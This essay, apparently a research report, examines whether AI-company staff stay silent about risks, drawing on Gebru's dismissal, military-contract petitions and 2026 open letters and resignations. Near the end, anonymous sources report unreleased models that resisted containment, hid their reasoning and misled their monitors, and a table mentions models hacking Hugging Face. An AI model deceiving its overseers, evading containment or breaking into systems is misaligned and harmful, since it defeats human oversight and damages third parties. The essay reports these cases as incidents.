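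They did find three other papers that Google had asked authors to soften. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft had warned that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said that they could promote accurate information and fairness, and the researchers had removed all references to Google's products.

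In February 2021, Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of another of the three papers, emailed hundreds of colleagues about how it had been edited. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had cut the finding that AI models leaked copyrighted text. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. That could explain removing a word like "breach", but it is a less convincing reason for replacing "concerns".

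### Protest, a second dismissal and an inquiry

Google staff and outside supporters published an open letter within a day or so of Gebru's exit. The signers called her termination retaliation and said that it "heralds danger" for others working on ethical AI (Allyn, 2020). They asked managers to meet her team and explain why they had rejected the paper. By the morning of December 4, the letter had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google employees (Fortune, 2020). BusinessLIVE later put the employee count at nearly 2,700, and AIWI gives a total of 7,000, so about 4,300 signers came from outside the company. Google had more than 100,000 staff, so fewer than 3% signed.

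The Ethical AI team sent its own letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, two weeks after Gebru left. The team members asked Google to offer her a more senior job, apologize and publicly commit to academic integrity (Fortune, 2020). They argued that they had to be free to do research that challenged the company's short-term interests.

Meanwhile, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents from her work email, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. The company suspended her in January and dismissed her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about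 Gebru's firing. Google described what she did and Mitchell explained why, so both accounts could be true. Neither shows whether Google would have dismissed someone who had moved the same files for another reason.

On the same day, Google announced the results of its inquiry into Gebru's exit. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that the company promised to streamline its publication process, introduce new procedures for sensitive departures and tie vice-presidents' pay partly to diversity goals. Dean apologized for not handling the situation "with more sensitivity". According to KTVZ, Gebru replied that Google now planned to do some of what it had fired her for requesting, without holding anyone accountable.

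Dean also told staff that the review of sensitive topics "is and was confusing". BusinessLIVE, citing a recording of the meeting, reports that Google was testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and that most papers would not need extra vetting. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The new process could therefore be easier for most researchers but harder for those studying the dangers of Google's products.

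### Signs of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid speech or research because they fear punishment, even though nobody has forbidden it. The edits Carlini described were a form of direct control by the company. There would be a chilling effect if an author used the milder words next time without a lawyer asking, or chose another subject.

A drop in critical papers might be a sign that researchers were holding back. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the year before the dispute, a baseline for later years. But a count would miss changes like the softening of the paper on recommendation systems, so someone would also have to compare the papers' contents. They would also have to separate the effect of the dismissals from that of the June 2020 rules. And if critics left and published elsewhere, Google's total would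 fall even if none of its remaining researchers were holding back.

A count of withdrawn submissions would miss the most famous case, *Stochastic Parrots*, which was published despite the order to retract it. The published version did not carry Google's name and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said the company had ordered her real name removed. The count would also miss studies that researchers abandoned before writing them up.

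In accounts from this period, staff describe being afraid more often than they describe holding back. Emily Bender, a linguist outside Google who co-wrote the paper, asked MIT Technology Review not to name her Google co-authors because they might face repercussions. Some researchers told Simonite that they feared closer policing of their work. One of them, Carlini, responded by emailing hundreds of people. Mitchell wrote of "chilling effects" in an internal email seen by Bloomberg, and Bender worried about a chilling effect on future research, but in these statements neither identified a study that anyone had dropped.

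Gebru gave the clearest testimony of silence, describing the time before she left. She wrote that she had stopped posting to the women's mailing list because she was harassed when she shared her experiences there. She also advised against writing more documents about diversity because she believed that speaking up was useless, a belief that research on other workplaces also identifies as a cause of silence. One Google researcher thought that Gebru's own manner had silenced people too, because some avoided certain technical topics for fear of being drawn into arguments about race and gender. Her departure may have made it easier for those colleagues to speak.

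David Baker, an engineering director with 16 years at Google, and Vinesh Kannan resigned over Gebru's treatment, according to AI News (2021). Bengio left for Apple after 14 years. Hanna and her teammate Dylan Baker followed in February 2022, and Dylan Baker wrote that Google's leaders would continue to "isolate, silence, and divide" workers who spoke up. Within 15 months, a team of about 12 had lost both leaders and at least two other members. They were critical when they left, so their resignations do not show that fear had silenced them, but colleagues no longer heard them in meetings after they had gone.

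### The speech that followed

The dismissals also led many people to speak out. Besides the open letter, the employee group Google Walkout for Change called on Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers, VentureBeat reported. AIWI credits the case with a formal congressional inquiry, though Simonite describes only a letter to Pichai from nine Democrats. Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute, which Hanna and Dylan Baker joined. The disputed paper probably gained readers too. Mitchell had expected people to find it boring, but Bender now maintains a University of Washington page, *Stochastic Parrots*, that collects press coverage and translations of the paper.

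Union organizing is harder to attribute to the dismissals. Fortune (2021) reports that Mitchell belonged to the new Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, and that the union was concerned about retaliation. But the union might have grown without either dismissal, since Google staff had already petitioned against military work and, according to the organizers, 20,000 of them had joined a walkout in 2018.

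This activity is compatible with a chilling effect because much of it concerned how Google treated its staff rather than the risks of its models. If 2,700 people sign a letter while five researchers quietly drop studies of Google's search engine, more people are speaking out, but the public learns less about the search engine. Observers can see the signatures but not the dropped studies, so they are likely to underestimate the loss. New institutes do not fully replace those studies, because their researchers can criticize Google freely but cannot examine its unreleased systems or attend its meetings.

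### What staff learn from a visible punishment

When a company punishes a critic and colleagues protest, other employees learn that speaking up may be riskier than they had thought and that more people may agree with them. The first lesson discourages them from speaking and the second encourages them. The average link between perceived support and speaking up is modest, so someone who had felt outnumbered and now felt part of a majority might become about 10 percentage points more likely to speak. If the punishment made the same person 20 points less likely to speak, the protest would offset only half of that drop. An employee who stayed silent would then be doing so out of fear, not because they misjudged their colleagues' views.

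Staff may not have learned much from the open letter about how many colleagues supported the paper. Simonite reports that even some people who disapproved of Gebru's behavior thought Google had handled the matter badly. Such people could sign to protest her treatment while disagreeing with her about language models, so a researcher with doubts about a new model could not assume that the 2,700 colleagues who signed shared them.

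Employees who have learned both lessons have good reason to speak in groups or anonymously. The leaked recording of Dean's meeting and the unnamed employees in several press reports fit this pattern. AIWI also found 16 anonymous cases in a single year, compared with six named cases over a much longer period. But it chose these 22 cases from more than 70, so the proportions partly reflect its selection.

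Google fired Mitchell after thousands of people had signed the letter. Employees who believed the company's explanation could conclude that they were safe if they did not move confidential files. Those who thought Google was punishing her for defending Gebru learned that even a large protest might not protect the next person to speak out.

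## Staff petitions over military contracts

In 2018, thousands of Google employees petitioned the company to stop helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract end. Staff later used the same method when they signed a letter about Gebru's exit.

A petition gives a minimum count of the people who share a concern. If 3,000 employees sign freely, at least 3,000 agree with the main demand. Those who don't sign may disagree, be afraid to sign or not know about the petition, so the true number could be far higher. The minimum is less reliable when people feel pressured to sign, as some OpenAI staff did in November 2023.

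A petition can also interrupt a spiral of silence, because signatures accumulate. In the worked example, people counted only the latest month's voices. Suppose instead that the 60 concerned staff out of 100 can sign a public list. Each month, everyone takes the number of names as the percentage of staff who are concerned, and that percentage is the chance that a concerned person who has not yet signed will do so. If the first estimate is 50%, 30 people sign in the first month. In the second, the other 30 each have a 30% chance of signing, which adds 9 names. The total reaches about 47 in the third month, 53 in the fourth, and eventually 60. This works only if everyone can see the list and signing is no riskier than speaking.

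### Project Maven

The news site Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to interpret drone footage with AI, as Gray (2018) recounts in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. In a letter to Sundar Pichai, which IT-Online (2018) printed, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

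More than 3,100 people had signed the letter when the New York Times reported on it, in a story that the think tank CNAS excerpted. The Software Ethics Casebook puts the April total at nearly 4,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 70,000 employees, according to Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*, so between 4% and 6% of them signed.

Google had encouraged its staff to speak out since its early days, and they had already circulated petitions on other subjects, according to a newspaper excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Staff also raised Maven at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended it. A spokesperson said most people had signed the Maven petition before Google could explain the work, which the company later called "non-offensive". Some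 signers might have changed their minds after hearing the explanation, but hundreds more people signed in April, and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned in protest.

Google then decided not to renew its work on the drone footage, and Amazon and Microsoft took it over, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. On June 7, Google published AI principles that pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military, as Casilli (2018) notes in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing*, a post about academics' letter supporting the staff. The petitioners won less than they asked for, because Google did not cancel the contract early or rule out other military work.

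### Microsoft's HoloLens contract

In February 2019, Microsoft staff also wrote a letter opposing their company's military work. The US Army had awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract for headsets based on HoloLens, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. According to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019), the employees wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and adopt a public policy confirming this, enforced by an independent ethics board. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract existed and now saw the Army adapting it for combat, according to a passage from the letter in PC Gamer's *'We did not sign up to develop weapons' say Microsoft employees*.

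The organizers circulated the letter on an internal messaging board and had more than 50 signatures on the first Friday, according to HeraldNet's *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war*. On Twitter, they claimed more than 100 within a day, Common Dreams (2019) reported, and Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* later gave their count as over 250. That was about 0.2% of Microsoft's roughly 130,000 employees. Gizmodo Australia noted that nobody knew whether any of the early signers worked on HoloLens.

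Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, refused within days. He told CNN that the company would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Tech.co's *Microsoft Employees Protest US Army Contract* reports that he argued Microsoft had a duty to support the government.

### Why Google gave way and Microsoft did not

The share of staff who signed Google's petition was about 25 times as large as the share who signed Microsoft's. That probably made Google's petition harder to ignore, especially once people began resigning. But employees may also be more willing to sign when they expect a petition to succeed, and Microsoft's staff had reason to doubt that theirs would. In June 2018, they had petitioned against the company's work for the US immigration enforcement agency, but Microsoft had declined to cancel that contract, according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees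 Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended military work in a blog post in October 2018, a month before the Army announced the HoloLens contract. According to a summary published by USC, he argued that weapons technology would develop more safely if technology experts took part than if they withdrew. Google, by contrast, had defended Maven as non-offensive, which partly conceded the petitioners' point that offensive work would be wrong.

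Google could give in to its staff by letting a pilot program expire, while Microsoft would have had to abandon a large contract it had just won. With only two cases and this many differences between them, it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

Both companies later changed their positions. In February 2025, Google removed its explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Employees had protested for months against the company's Israeli military contracts, but it acted after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protests may not have been decisive.

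### From sit-ins to the Anthropic dispute

Google's contract with Israel's government, Project Nimbus, led to staff sit-ins in 2024. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, reports that the company fired US employees who protested. Some employees may have concluded that signing a petition had become dangerous, though the firings don't show this, because a sit-in can disrupt work in a way that a petition does not.

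The firings also alerted people who had not known about the contract. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, said she first learned of Nimbus this way. London had no internal movement at the time, and she didn't know what else to do, so she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons later put her in touch with staff who were organizing a union. Liguori may have had allies all along without being able to identify them, as the spiral of silence would predict, but one person's recollection cannot show how common this was.

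A new round of letters began in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government canceled Anthropic's contracts and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 Google AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Google's models.

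Staff of Google and OpenAI also signed a joint open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. Lee (2026) counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI on Friday, February 27. Later that day or soon after, the total passed 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*, an article in the partisan magazine The New American, gave 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI as of a Monday morning. Nolan gave a total of nearly 900 on March 10.

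The organizers worked for neither company. They checked that signers were employees but let them withhold their names, and about half had done so when Engadget counted. Only the named signers showed they were willing to be identified to their managers.

The signers of the letter covered in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which would work only if "none of us know where the others stand". They were trying to correct mistaken beliefs between companies, much as a published staff poll could within one. But executives could still ignore what the staff had learned about each other. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic, then made his own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski,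 who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal. After criticism from staff and a customer boycott, Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supported Anthropic in a court filing. They included Dean, who had defended Google in its dispute with Gebru, so dissent over military work extended to senior staff.

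In April, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They warned that harmful uses on classified systems "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google agreed to the classified Pentagon deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had since gathered around a thousand signatures.

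| Petition | Signers | Company staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven (2018) | 3,100 to nearly 4,000 | 70,000 | 4–6% |
| Microsoft, HoloLens (2019) | Over 250 | 130,000 | 0.2% |
| Google, *We Will Not Be Divided* (2026) | 691 | 187,000 | 0.4% |
| Google, classified work (2026) | 600 to about 1,000 | 187,000 | 0.3–0.5% |

The share of Google staff who signed the 2026 petitions was about a tenth of the share who had signed against Maven. Staff may have become more comfortable with military work, or people who objected to it may have left. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, pointed to layoffs and cost-cutting, which have made employees easier to replace and protest riskier. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, and some had never heard of the letter, because Google had not discussed either internally. A low number of signatures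 therefore cannot show how many employees would have objected.

### A union ballot at Google DeepMind

A union ballot could measure staff opinion better than another open letter, because staff vote privately and opponents' votes are counted too. In May 2026, DeepMind employees asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 staff linked to its London office. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% supported the bid (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). But people who had already joined the union were likely to support it, and nobody had polled the rest of the staff.

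Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On November 12, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a WIRED report. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expected a vote soon among 1,200 employees. Even high turnout would be an imperfect measure of concern about military contracts, since some staff may want a union for other reasons and some critics of the contracts may not want one.

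### Why this concern was easier to share

Maven was a specific project with a contract that Google could end, so thousands of employees could unite behind one demand. Employees who fear that humans will lose control of future AI have no comparable project to oppose, and they may want anything from more tests to a complete halt. Most Google employees could also oppose Maven without questioning their own jobs, whereas a researcher who thinks their company should not build more capable models may be objecting to their whole team's daily work.

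Google employees objected to Maven on moral rather than technical grounds, so they needed no expertise in drones to say that the company should stay out of war. Employees who warn about losing control of AI are making a prediction that more senior researchers can dispute, so they risk looking incompetent. Press coverage also made it easier to speak up about Maven, because staff could discuss it without revealing a secret. With an unreleased model, security rules may stop them from comparing what they know.

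These advantages make sharing a concern easier, but staff can speak without them. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori, who quit in October, with a wave of researchers who had left over fears that AI might turn against humanity. In 2026, AI staff also signed a letter on slowing AI development. Liguori's objections had broadened by the time she resigned. She told colleagues that racing to deploy AI systems that act on their own would be a "net evil" in present society, which is much harder to turn into a demand about one contract.

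### Limits on internal discussion

Google's staff had open internal channels in 2018, but Laura Nolan told Fortune that after Maven the company "started to crack down on internal communication", shutting down many mailing lists and its internal social network. She resigned over Maven, so some of her account may be secondhand, and Google could have had other reasons for the closures. But fewer shared channels would help explain why some employees never heard of the April 2026 letter. Outside organizers can collect signatures without a company's systems, as they did for *We Will Not Be Divided*, but employees then depend more on the press to learn what their colleagues think.

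Google has not ended all internal discussion. In the autumn of 2026, after Liguori's resignation, some DeepMind staff in Britain checked their contracts and found a clause that banned them from criticizing the company for life. Dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", according to Washington Post reporting in IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On October 30, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. The company also removed the ban on post-employment criticism from new hires' contracts, but not from existing ones. Liguori and another former researcher had already publicized the clause, so the internal discussion may not have been what persuaded Google to act.

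## What colleagues did once others spoke publicly

If AI staff keep quiet because each wrongly thinks they are alone, one public statement should quickly lead many others to speak. Staff had two chances to follow such a statement in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed a letter about controlling the pace of AI development, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone.

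### The July letter

In the letter, published on July 28, the signers wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. They said no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. On the letter's website, Pacing the Frontier (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such research.

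The open letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this wording because people could sign without deciding whether the time for a slowdown had come or how bad the dangers were. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes how much the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI carelessly could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race". The number of signatures therefore measures support for having the option to slow down rather than fear of a catastrophe.

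Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had circulated the letter among themselves before it came out. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort. Neither report explains how the organizers checked that signers worked where they said they did. The organizers evidently knew who some signers were, since an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said that he had signed with his real name and that they had preferred to list him under his pseudonym.

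A GitHub user copied the list on the day it was published (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Just under a quarter of them (267) withheld their names. By comparison, about half the signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* were anonymous when Engadget counted them in February, and all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously.

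Signing was safer this time because executives had signed too, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic publicly supported the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with management at least as much as dissenting from it. Those who withheld their names may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than punishment from their managers.

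That evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with headcounts from LinkedIn, in figures that thezvi reprinted.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are rough because people write their own LinkedIn profiles. The figure for Google is probably too high, since its signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. Google's 199 signers are about 0.1% of its roughly 187,000 employees.

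Anthropic's share was about twice the share of Google staff who signed the Maven petition. But about 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign a letter that their chief executive had signed, and fear of management probably wasn't the reason for most of them. Some may have disagreed, while others may not have seen the letter before it came out or thought that enough colleagues had already signed. Thezvi suspected that the organizers had concentrated on senior staff. If so many people don't sign when the risk is low, a small number of signatures on a riskier petition is a poor measure of how many employees share its concern.

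### What happened after publication

The list grew to 1,224 names by the next day and to 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison. The August 2 total was 190 names, or about 17%, higher than on the day of publication. In the earlier example of a public petition at a company where 60 of 100 staff were concerned, the list doubled from 30 names to 60 as people saw how many others agreed.

This smaller increase is only weak evidence against there being a large hidden group of employees waiting for others to sign first. In past studies, perceived support has had a modest effect on average, so even a successful letter might not attract many more signatures. Suppose 2,000 other employees quietly agreed with the letter, and seeing the list persuaded all of them that they were in the majority. If this made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to sign, about 200 more would sign, close to the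 190 who did. But those 190 might instead have first heard of the letter when it made the news.

Employees might also have learned before publication that their colleagues agreed with them. If the organizers showed people the names of those who had already signed, a reluctant researcher could have seen colleagues' names in early July. This can't be determined from the final list, which does not show when each person signed or whose names they had seen. The organizers could release that information without identifying anyone, for example by publishing daily counts of new signatures and the date signers could first see the list.

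Some signers hoped the letter would change what people believed about one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in the United States, China and the various companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Both were thinking mainly of trust between rivals. An Anthropic employee who had known for years that most of their team was worried might still have learned something about employees at a rival company from the 62 signatures at Meta.

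### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned on September 8 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity there vested. His post had more than 115 million views within a day.

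He also wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but expressed fear to him in private. If staff had been silent because they misjudged one another's views, his account gave them the information they lacked.

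Two Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a thread also saying that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026).

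Later that week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. On Friday, September 11, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Staff at three companies had spoken under their own names within four days.

But most of these people had spoken before. Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter by name, so any colleague could already have found them on the list. In September they expressed a much stronger fear in their own words, which took a different kind of courage from signing alongside a chief executive. Still, if a resignation had revealed a hidden group, one would expect more of them to be speaking for the first time. The press tends to quote prominent people, though, and less well-known employees may have posted for the first time without any reporter noticing.

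The filmed testimonies collected by Palisade Research also include Neel Nanda, who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 and the July letter in 2026. Public concern can seem to be spreading when only the same hard core, a few people like him, is speaking again. To detect a real spread, researchers would have to count people who had never signed or said anything before.

### Private agreement and public silence

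One Anthropic employee responded to Coxon's post with "It's what we've all been saying" and added, "It's just public-facing now," according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and called this a good thing. Employees also joked that they had lost count of the private AI safety chats they were in.

The members of that chat knew they agreed with each other, so pluralistic ignorance among them cannot explain why they had not told the public. After more than 500 colleagues had signed the July letter, worried staff elsewhere at Anthropic probably did not think they were alone either. They could still have underestimated how many shared the stronger fear of extinction, since the letter did not mention it.

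Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, gave another explanation for the public silence. He told the New York Times that people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Leahy works outside the AI developers and has an interest in people believing that more insiders are coming forward. His account is still compatible with the messages, because a researcher may discuss extinction freely with colleagues at dinner but expect journalists or relatives to think they have lost their mind.

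That would resemble Noelle-Neumann's original theory, because the feared majority is the general public. It would not be employee silence if the researcher had told managers everything. Coxon said he had heard the fear from executives and senior researchers themselves, so at least some people with authority already knew about it.

Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the July hack to discuss what to do, and many had agreed that companies were building AI too rapidly. Six people said that after Coxon's post, some workers urged top executives to pause. His resignation may have prompted staff who had only shared their concerns with one another to make this demand, though the report does not rule out that someone had made it earlier.

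The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports that Coxon asked researchers whether they would stay quiet because progress felt inevitable or use the moment to push for different conditions. That reason for silence has little to do with feeling alone, because people who believe nothing can stop the race may keep quiet even if many colleagues agree with them.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff addresses that problem more directly than a poll would. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on September 10. Its founders wanted stronger safeguards and a way for workers to collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments." Mishkin told staff who were considering resigning to also ask how they could use their leverage by staying. Such a group is useful even to people who already know what their colleagues think, because fifty researchers who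 refuse to work on a training run are much harder to replace than one. The New York Times did not report how many people had joined.

### Incidents, executives and colleagues

It is hard to tell how much of this speech was a response to other staff, because employees were also reacting to a security incident and to their own executives.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and executives | Staff |
|---|---|---|
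| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work | |
| Week before the letter | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked the company Hugging Face | Employees meet to discuss what to do |
| July 28 | Altman says AI development may have to be paced | More than 1,100 sign the letter |
| September 8 | | Coxon resigns; Hubinger and Marks support him |
| September 10–11 | | Mishkin announces the coalition; Kirsch speaks |
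| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress; Altman agrees | |

The Hugging Face hack gave employees a new reason to worry, so more of them would probably have spoken even if they had always judged their colleagues' views correctly. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the hack "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment on the July letter. Coxon said that such incidents had increased his concern. If employees were circulating the letter before OpenAI's disclosure, the hack cannot have prompted the letter, but it may still have led more people to sign.

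Before either public statement, executives had made it safer to speak. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that on the day the letter came out, Altman said in a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, had the largest share of signers. Google had the smallest, and responded only that it was committed to developing AI safely. This fits the idea that staff follow their leaders, but the companies may also attract people with different views about AI.

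The order of events in September suggests that colleagues played a somewhat larger role. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, so it cannot have encouraged Hubinger, Marks or Kirsch. Coxon and his supporters may have put pressure on Amodei, though he could already have been working on the 3,800-word essay for some time. The order is less clear at OpenAI because Pachocki had published his own warning earlier in the week (Fortune, 2026).

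Public opinion had also changed. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, there was little organized opposition to AI for their departures to strengthen. Fortune (2026) reports that in February and March 2026 a majority opposed data centers for the first time. This may explain why Coxon's post reached so many more people. An employee who expects a sympathetic audience has less reason to worry about sounding extreme, although opposing a data center is not the same as fearing extinction.

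Sutskever and Leike's departures in 2024 were highly visible to other staff, but only 13 people signed the Right to Warn letter a few weeks later. In July 2026, after a serious incident but before Coxon resigned, over 1,100 people signed a letter that executives supported. Visible dissent by colleagues was evidently not enough on its own to draw many signatures in 2024. But the signers also made different requests. Those in 2024 wanted companies to give up some of their power over critics, while those in 2026 asked the government to develop tools that OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted too.

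### Unnamed sources in November

Many employees still preferred to speak anonymously after these public statements. On November 24, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had become difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

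The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether the companies should keep their best models for internal use. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

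Two dozen sources cannot show how many employees hold these views. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and reporters choose people who know about a dispute rather than a representative sample. When the sources said "many employees", they were estimating their colleagues' opinions. But they also described open internal debate, so it is unlikely that each of them thought they were alone in their views.

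Their anonymity is more consistent with fear and secrecy. Hubinger could give his estimate of the chance of human extinction without revealing a test result, whereas Mills's sources described how unreleased models behaved and criticized executives who made decisions about their careers. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material. So staff who had signed the July letter by name could have had good reason to stay anonymous in this story, even if they believed most of their colleagues agreed with them.

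An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. As Mills quoted them, neither spokesperson disputed that employees were worried or answered the complaint that executives had lost touch with the danger. Outsiders can see whether releases slow down, but they cannot tell from a delay whether an employee's objection caused it.

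## Which opinions are hard to voice at which company

A spiral of silence discourages people from voicing views they think are rare around them, so it should silence different opinions at different companies. The staff who backed Coxon in public were voicing a fear that many of their colleagues share. That fear may be harder to voice at other companies, and Anthropic staff may find other opinions harder to express.

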